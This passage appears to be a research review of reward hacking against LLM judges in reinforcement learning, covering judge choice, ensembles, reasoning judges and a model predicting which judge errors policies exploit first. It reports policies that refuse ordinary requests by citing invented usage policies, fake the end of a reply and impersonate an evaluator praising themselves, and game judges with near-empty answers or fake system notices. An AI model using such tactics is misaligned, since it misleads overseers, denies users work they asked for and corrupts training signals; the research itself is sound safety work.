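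In the table, GPT-4o-mini graded the trained policies' answers to 3,931 English HealthBench questions, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regraded the same answers. The last column comes from a smaller test that cut replies off at 1,024 tokens. A dash means the study gives no figure.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
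|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | – | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 | 0.290 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 | 43% |

The policy scored 0.043 higher when trained with the best judge than with the worst. Training with the worst judge improved its score by 0.039, so for this policy the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether it was trained at all.

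The ranking doesn't follow the judges' general strength. GPT-4o-mini came first, although it was the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, and gpt-oss-120b, the strong judge there, came third. The test favoured GPT-4o-mini in two ways. First, it graded the policy it had trained. That policy scored 0.031 lower when GLM-5.3-Flash graded it instead, while the policy trained with DeepSeek lost only 0.007. Second, the runs lasted 100 steps, which may have been too few for GPT-4o-mini's errors to do much damage. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked around step 200. Price didn't predict the ranking either. The policy trained with GPT-4o, which is larger and more expensive than GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.335, and 0.285 when GLM-5.3-Flash graded it.

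Answer length also varied widely depending on which judge was used in training, and this changes the ranking again. When the test cut replies off at 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, presumably because most of its answers were cut off before the end. The policy trained with Gemini ranked second of four in this test, although it came last in the full test. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a length penalty during training cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score on this test from 0.296 to 0.314.

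On science questions the differences between judges are less certain. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, averaged over five training runs per judge. But when the researchers tested one trained policy per judge, shuffling the answer options ten times, accuracy ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%.

### Combining two judges

Averaging two judges' grades didn't help much in *Judging the Judges*, though it might cancel some errors if the judges make different mistakes. A policy trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's grades scored 0.307, between the policies trained on Gemini's grades alone (0.296) and DeepSeek's alone (0.338).

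The researchers then tried two changes. The first gives more weight to the more certain judge. Each judge spreads its probability over grades from 1 to 5, and its weight is 1 / (1 + variance of that distribution). If one judge puts all its probability on 4, its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. If another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, its mean is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined grade is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

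The other change ignores answers on which the judges disagree strongly. On the medical prompts, an answer counted as disputed if the two grades differed by more than 1.2 points, which is 30% of the scale. The algorithm gave each disputed answer the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so that its advantage was zero.

| Judges | How their grades became a reward | HealthBench score |
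|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disputed answers ignored | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by certainty | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, disputed answers ignored | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by certainty, disputed answers ignored | 0.364 |

The combination of both changes beat every judge used alone, and it kept its lead when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading (0.355). Oddly, ignoring disputed answers helped a good deal with one pair of judges, but with the other pair the plain average then did worse than either judge alone. The score also seems too sensitive to the cut-off for ignoring answers. In the smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, moving the cut-off from 30% to 35% of the scale reduced the share of ignored answers only from 5% to 2%, yet the score fell from 0.330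 to 0.273. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the study repeated training with several seeds only for the science test, and its HealthBench intervals cover the choice of questions but not the variation between runs. On the science test, the ensemble's lead over the best single judge (41.2% against 40.6%) was not statistically significant.

Further runs paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The two disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the 25,600 answers examined, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher grade in 99.6% of those cases. One question asked whether a mother's need for bone marrow could justify overriding her child's refusal to donate. According to the rubric, it was essential to state clearly that the need could not justify this. The answer argued that it could, but GPT-4o-mini still graded it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

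Ignoring disputes therefore mostly stops a lenient judge from rewarding answers that break the rubric. It also stops the stricter judge from penalising them, since their advantage becomes zero instead of negative. Ignoring disputes isn't enough by itself, though. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped to identify disputes, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without any filter.

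### Larger judges on school mathematics

HealthBench scores come from another judge, so they can't fully establish whether a policy improved. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* uses school mathematics instead, where the correct answers are known but hidden from the training judge. Its policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of the test problems before reinforcement learning. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Given a problem and a solution, each judge assessed whether the final answer was right, without reasoning first, and its calibrated probability of "yes" was the reward.

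In the 12 combinations of policy and judge, no average gain in accuracy exceeded 0.04 at any checkpoint. Acceptance by the training judge rose in all 11 combinations where the study recorded it. These are the results for the smaller policy with five of the judges:

| Judge | AUC before training | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 | Answers the judge accepted, step 0 → 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
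| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 |

The fooled fraction measures how far the judge's false-positive rate has moved from its starting value towards 100%. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted 16% of the small policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training, so its fooled fraction was (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

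Within each family of models, policies fooled the larger judge less deeply. But size predicts the result poorly across families. The Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC doesn't fully explain the differences either, because the Llama judge and the Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters started with almost the same AUC and ended 0.15 apart.

In 220 wrong answers that judges accepted, the policies had written fluent, confident solutions, not special phrases that trick a judge. Most had a wrong plan (127) or an arithmetic error (54). The strongest judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

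Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training recipe was too weak to teach mathematics to such small models, so the study repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), which means its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the recipe may explain why its accuracy stayed flat under some judges. The recipe does not explain why its accuracy fell under others, because it stayed near 0.33 with correct answers as the reward but dropped below 0.10 with the weakest judges.

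The training log alone would make the result look better. For the smaller policy and the Qwen2.5-3B judge, accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Most of this rise came from less random sampling. The policy gave its most probable answer more often, but that answer was right no more often than before. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was based on the correct answers, so it is a side effect of the training recipe, not a sign of reward hacking.

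### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about why policies fool some judges sooner and more thoroughly than others. One explanation is the judge's own skill at telling good answers from bad ones, and the other is the capability gap, meaning how strong the judge is compared with the policy. If skill is decisive, a good judge can remain in use as policies improve, but if the gap is decisive, every judge will eventually become unsafe to train against.

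In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". At Google DeepMind, they trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%, and then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. When an answer key determined the reward instead, the policy reached 77.3%.

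When the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it faster. This fits the view that exploitation depends on the capability gap between the policy and the judge, but it fits equally well the view that exploitation depends on the judge's own skill, because weakening the judge also widens the gap if the policy stays the same. To separate the two, an experiment has to change the policy while keeping the same judge, or pair different judges with different policies so that the gap is similar.

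*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* defines the capability gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The gap is 2.40 for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion Qwen judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5-billion policy with the 7-billion judge. The fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps with the first pair and 90 with the second, although on the capability-gap view the first judge should take at least as long to fool. In another comparison chosen in advance, the pair with the larger gap also got there sooner, taking 19 steps with a gap of 1.76 against 37 steps with a gap of 0.99.

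The correlations across all 12 combinations also lean towards the judge's skill:

| | Correlation with the judge's AUC | Correlation with the capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| How deeply the policy fooled the judge | −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14) | −0.30 (−0.80 to 0.34) |
| How long the judge held out | 0.51 (−0.18 to 0.92) | 0.15 (−0.52 to 0.72) |

Only the correlation between depth and AUC clearly differs from zero, but this doesn't establish that AUC is a better predictor than the gap. That would require the two correlations in each row to differ from each other, and in both rows the interval for the difference touches zero. There is little information to separate the two predictors, because the gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, and with two policies that number takes only two values. The 12 combinations also share judges and policies, so they amount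 to fewer than 12 independent observations.

A more basic problem is that the experiment barely tests the case Kenton and colleagues describe, in which the judge is weaker than the model it grades. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters graded the 1.5-billion policy, but it was only slightly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. This smaller judge also came from a different generation of models. The judge it was compared with already had a fooled fraction of 0.965, which left almost no room for a worse result.

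AUC also depends on the policy being judged, because the study computes it on the policy's own answers. The same 3-billion-parameter judge has an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's. AUC therefore already includes part of the gap it is supposed to exclude.

Some evidence comes from experiments that changed only the policy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, larger policies learned to exploit the weak judge about as much as the smallest one did. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a policy of 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one of 1.2 billion, although they mention that this contradicted other internal results. For now, the judge's own skill seems a better explanation than the gap between judge and policy, at least when the policy is not far ahead. Nobody has yet run the decisive comparison, which would use a policy clearly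 more capable than its judge.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Letting a judge reason before it gives a score can strengthen it without using a larger model, and this works well on fixed test sets. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had small Qwen3 models pick the better of two answers from RewardBench, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter judge improved by about 10 points on average, using less than twice the computation. Its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 60% to 79%. It also gave more consistent verdicts when another model padded the worse answer (83%, against 74% without reasoning).

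On safety questions, however, a written rubric helped more than reasoning, giving 95% accuracy rather than 88%. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse than guessing on difficult chat comparisons, scoring below 50% with or without reasoning.

These tests use answers that other models had already written, so the answers don't adapt to the judge. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used reasoning judges in training, where the policy does adapt. They made the judges by training Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, their reference judge. Judges without reasoning learned only the scores. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well, and were then trained with GRPO, which gave higher rewards for scores closer to the reference. The GRPO stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share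 of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 prompts for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference judge scored each policy on 1,000 other prompts. The reasoning judges needed 32 GPUs, as many as the policy's own training, and a full run took about 120 hours.

Larger judges that didn't reason delayed reward hacking and let the reference score peak higher, but the score still declined, even with a judge of 14 billion parameters. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. A reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters was too weak for this. The scores of policies trained with it declined, though less than with a judge of the same size that didn't reason.

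#### How the policies earned their high scores

Liu and colleagues read the answers behind this apparent success and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests by citing a usage policy it had made up, which prohibited exactly what the user wanted. It then inserted text meant to look like the end of its reply and went on in the voice of an evaluator who praised the refusal. The researchers checked over 100 answers and found the same strategy throughout.

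The reference judge mistook the invented policy for a real one and gave such answers high scores. The researchers had already instructed it to look for answers written to manipulate the score and to rate them very low, because earlier runs had produced some. They also tried adding warnings about this particular pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. The study used GPT-4.1 to score the Arena-Hard benchmark by comparing each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. On the creative writing questions, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), both far more capable models at the time. It scored only 39.1% on the harder, more technical prompts, and the two Qwen policies didn't do as well on the benchmark. All the judges date from 2025, and newer ones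 may be harder to fool, but the study didn't test any.

The steep rise in reference scores late in training came largely from deception. The slower rise before it may have reflected real improvement, since the deceptive strategy seems to have emerged only after long exploration, but no human graded the answers from that period.

This case also limits a common argument for using a reference judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) correctly points out that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve up or down, so it can't make the reference score fall while the training score rises. Here, though, the reference judge's bias grew as the policy moved towards answers that this judge overrated, so the two curves rose together.

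Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour in mathematics, with a judge that reasoned and a policy that had not been trained to imitate such behaviour. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them when training was 30% complete. Over the whole run, the judge's written evaluation shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A policy can thus undo some of the benefit of reasoning by making the judge reason less carefully.

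### Which features of the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why reasoning judges led to such different policies. Agreement in the table is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
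| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, learned to reason without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, learned to reason without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell most |
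| 8 billion, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Between short and long |

Judges that learned to reason only by being rewarded for matching the reference scores led to the same reward hacking as judges that didn't reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning was essential. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without further training, also brought only limited improvement, although the rewards it gave rose quickly.

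The length of the judges' reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained judges on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judges reached high training rewards fastest and showed the most reward hacking. The medium length produced better policies, especially the one based on Qwen2.5, but they still scored lower on average than those trained with the longest.

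Giving the judge rubrics did not make up for its lack of reasoning. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning used it both during its own fine-tuning and while training policies. The rubrics contained useful information, since they raised the agreement of an untrained judge of the same size from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, however, they added only about 2 points, and the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

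A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. The researchers tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and the Llama policy, and hacking appeared at every weight. The penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the policy may still learn the same exploits.

Pairwise judging led to the same outcome through different tactics. An 8-billion-parameter judge picked the reference judge's preferred answer 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. The policy trained without reasoning hacked its judge. The one trained with reasoning scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to o3 on both. Its answers again contained false endings and self-praise, and they also added requirements to the user's request that the answers themselves met. GPT-4.1 often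 treated these as the user's own and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

Kenton and colleagues also found that hacking developed faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored one. The judge chose on grounds other than correctness, although they had hoped that seeing a correct solution next to a wrong one would make the error easier to spot. Comparison gives the policy a clearer signal of what the judge prefers, which helps only to the extent that the judge prefers better answers.

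### Why agreement scores hid the difference

Three judges in the table have agreement scores of 85.9, 86.0 and 86.0 but led to three different results. One reason is that a policy moves away from the kinds of answers in the test set as it trains.

One extreme error among the test set's 738 examples would barely have lowered the judge's agreement score. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and for numerical scores both are average squared differences. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3, so that the squared difference between two random scores averages 18. A judge that gives one worthless answer a 9 instead of a 0 adds 81/738, or 0.11, to the observed disagreement. This lowers alpha by 0.11/18, or about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. But this one weakness is enough to ruin the training if a policy can produce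 that kind of answer for any prompt.

Another reason is that two judges with the same agreement score can make different mistakes. A judge that copied the reference judge's reasoning probably also copied some of its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool that judge will tend to fool the reference judge too. A judge that learned only from scores has different errors, and exploiting them doesn't raise the policy's score from the reference judge. This would explain why imitation mattered so much in the experiment, and it would mean that part of the reasoning judges' apparent advantage came from sharing the reference judge's weaknesses.

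Imitation of the reference judge can't be the full explanation, because judges with short reasoning also imitated it, and their policies did worst under it. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which none of the judges had imitated. Longer reasoning probably blocks the simpler exploits as well, so the policy keeps searching until it finds one that works on capable judges in general.

A better test would include newly labelled answers from late in training. This would have exposed the problem with the judges without reasoning, because the reference judge gave those answers low scores. But the test would have been more misleading for the reasoning judges, because the reference judge would have labelled the invented refusals as excellent and the judge that accepted them would have received full marks for agreement.

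## Which of a judge's errors the model exploits first

A judge usually has many weaknesses, but a training run tends to exploit only one or two of them. If developers could predict which ones, they would know what to fix first.

Researchers usually look for a judge's weaknesses with static tests, in which they show it bad answers and count how many it accepts, without training a policy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned to such tests after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of the collapsed policy's answers.

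The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers to questions from five datasets. The answers included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The judges also had the reference answer, so they only had to check whether each answer matched it.

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (1 is perfect) | Near-empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one answer on one dataset |
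|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 67% | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 15% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | – | 6% | 37% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o, and far more often than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics fell from 88% to zero, which supports this explanation. Having a judge reason first did not reliably prevent the error. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned first and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its acceptance rate on the same problems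 rose from 13% to 88%.

These tests show what a judge accepts, but they don't predict what a policy will do. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:", "Solution", a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." about equally often, each around 91% of the time. The collapsed policy nevertheless wrote "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers and the step-by-step sentence in 3%. (The training questions came from another dataset, so the acceptance rates there may have differed somewhat.)

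Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, based their static tests on exploits from their own training, where a policy had discovered unprompted that empty symbols and gibberish could fool a judge. One small judge failed these tests at high rates, yet the policy trained against it didn't exploit it. The policy did exploit a more accurate judge that the researchers had made by fine-tuning the first one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from this odd result.

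### Exposure

A policy can learn an exploit only if it happens to write it and the judge happens to accept it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as the policy's propensity, or how often it produces the pattern before training, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

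Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, and three bad patterns turn up among them:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone "{" | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |
| "Thought process:" | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |
| A fake system notice | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |

"Thought process:" would rank first in a static test of the judge, and the fake notice would rank first in a count of patterns in the policy's answers. The lone bracket ranks first on neither measure but receives the most rewards. A pattern that the judge always accepts but the policy never writes has an exposure of zero. Each reward makes a pattern slightly more frequent, which leads to more rewards, so an early lead tends to grow.

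### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small policy that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, compared its answers with the reference answers. The researchers also measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 patterns, most of them from Huang and colleagues' tests, on 471 problems. The judges differed greatly. xVerify, a specialised judge, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a model from 2026, rejected nearly every pattern except a lone "{", which it accepted 85% of the time.

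The policy almost never wrote these patterns without further training. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the 14, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded about 0.03 such answers per step. The researchers therefore made the patterns more common by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Every pattern was used at all three rates across three starting policies, so its frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges.

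The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, including three controls without planted patterns. Every ten steps, the researchers measured the share of the policy's outputs that were wrong, matched a pattern and fooled the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs and in none of the controls. In all 12, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, like the bracket in the example.

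Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy will exploit a given pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 93.7% of the time. A static test is therefore quite good at separating dangerous patterns from harmless ones, but much worse at predicting which dangerous pattern the policy will exploit first. The judge's overall accuracy was a misleading predictor, ranking the patterns correctly 37.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

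Exposure also explains the odd result from Huang and colleagues. In the new experiment, the more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the less accurate judge it was made from accepted them on 13% and 37%. On difficult problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. With the less accurate judge, exposure exceeded that level only in the run where the policy exploited the judge. The researchers derived this threshold from their own results, but it also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three held-out judges.

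#### How long exploitation takes

The winning patterns took off sooner the higher their exposure. In the main runs, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited, which suggests that the process needs roughly a few hundred. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step *t* at which exploitation begins to the exposure *x*:

log *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 log *x*

Doubling a pattern's exposure therefore roughly halves the time before it takes off. By this formula, the lone bracket in the example would take off after about 89 steps, and "Thought process:" would take off after about 119 if it had no competitor.

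#### Predictions made before training

The researchers fitted the formula after seeing the main runs, so they recorded further predictions before starting ten new runs. Four of these repeated an earlier run with one pattern automatically rejected, as if a developer had fixed that error in the judge. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Those three predictions were also within 20 steps of when exploitation actually began. Rejecting the pattern exploited first in the earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another, because the model exploited a different pattern instead.

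In the other six runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and one of exposure's two factors to the other. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of answers before training | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited from step |
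|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.2% | 61% | 3.4 | 50 |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.4% | 90% | 0.9 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.6% | 69% | 4.6 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6% | 86% | 1.2 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.6% | 90% | 3.7 | 50 |
| | Fake system notice | 2.0% | 30% | 1.6 | never |

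Exposure correctly predicted which error the model would exploit first in all six cases. Exploitation began 19 to 31 steps earlier than the formula predicted, but within the range the researchers had recorded. They trained only from starting policies in which the error expected to be exploited first had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the other, and they dropped one pair because its ranking was too uncertain. The six correct predictions therefore cover only cases where one error had clearly more exposure, and the order would be harder to predict if the two were close.

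### Why easy prompts protected the judge

Lyu and colleagues ran the four main judges on two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Before training, the policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. The policy exploited the judges only on the hard problems. On the easy ones, it did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

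This is partly because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when few answers in its group succeed. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones, so the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

The average also determines whether a pattern gains anything at all. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time does well when it accepts 20% of other answers. When it accepts 65% of them, the same pattern falls below average, and training makes it rarer. The researchers combine these effects in a second score:

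expected advantage = propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. In the run that exposure predicted wrongly, it ranked the fake system notice first. That pattern had a false-positive rate of 30% against a *q* of 26%, which gives an advantage of only about 0.09 per answer, and the policy never adopted it. The new score doesn't rank the notice first, but it would have picked another wrong pattern. Over the 24 main-judge runs, the new score did slightly better than exposure (99.3% against 97.4%), mostly because it gives a lower rank to the ignored patterns on easy problems.

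The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the mechanism follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. This is awkward for developers, who often want to train on hard prompts because the policy has the most to learn from them.

### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts which pattern the model exploits first but not necessarily which it exploits last. In four two-pattern runs, the pattern that was not exploited first had the higher false-positive rate. In three of those runs, it caught up 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first pattern by step 300.

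The moving average explains this too. Suppose the policy has learned to answer almost everything with a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. The average in each group is then about 61%, and the pattern stops spreading. A rival pattern accepted 90% of the time now scores well above that average, and it will spread if the policy still writes it occasionally. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the rival, and the first pattern remained dominant. A static test may therefore predict the end of a long run better than its beginning.

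The experiment was careful but narrow. The policy was small, the exploits were mostly crude, and a program could recognise each of them. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent runs. The experiment differs from ordinary training most in that its patterns were planted. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into "Thought Process:" without any planting, perhaps because a 7-billion-parameter model often opens its solutions that way and sometimes stops there. That would fit the exposure account, but testing it would require knowing how often the policy did this before training.

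### Biases in judges of open-ended answers

Judges of open-ended answers usually make subtler errors than accepting a bracket. Wang and colleagues studied such errors in the bonus experiment described earlier. They used Qwen3-4B as the policy, and a second judge added 0.5 points to the ordinary judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. They tested four features, one per run, on instruction following and medical questions.

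They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of top-scoring answers that showed the feature.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Stock phrases such as "feel free" | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
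| Words such as "empower" | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Instructions | none | – |
| Three-part format | Medical | none | – |

Wang and colleagues separate how soon a policy finds a bias from how fast it then exploits the bias. In five of the six runs with hacking, the feature spread quickly once the policy had found it. In the sixth, the three-part format spread slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to write. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

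On both tasks, the policy started exploiting self-praise last, but self-praise did the most harm. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score ended at 36.1, compared with 43.2 and 44.4 in the runs with bonuses for the two biases that the policy exploited early.

#### Does the odds ratio explain the order?

The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature is among good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad answers contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Wang and colleagues argue that a feature with a high ratio spreads early because training reinforces it along with the good answers it appears in. A feature with a low ratio tends to appear in answers that training discourages.

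The order in the table fits this explanation quite well, but the evidence comes from six runs, and the researchers' own checks weaken it. They repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the three-part format started about 180 to 190 steps later than the stock medical phrases, even though it had a higher odds ratio. With the original bonus, the odds ratios support the explanation when measured over the first 60 steps (0.86 for the format, 0.91 for the phrases) but contradict it when measured over the first 30 (1.01 and 0.78).

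Another possible explanation is exposure, meaning how often the policy shows each feature at the start. The second judge rewards a feature wherever it detects it, so all eight runs have a similar acceptance rate, and the order in which the model exploits the features should depend mainly on exposure. The odds ratio doesn't measure exposure. It is 1 for any feature that is equally common in good and bad answers, whether the feature appears in half of them or a thousandth.

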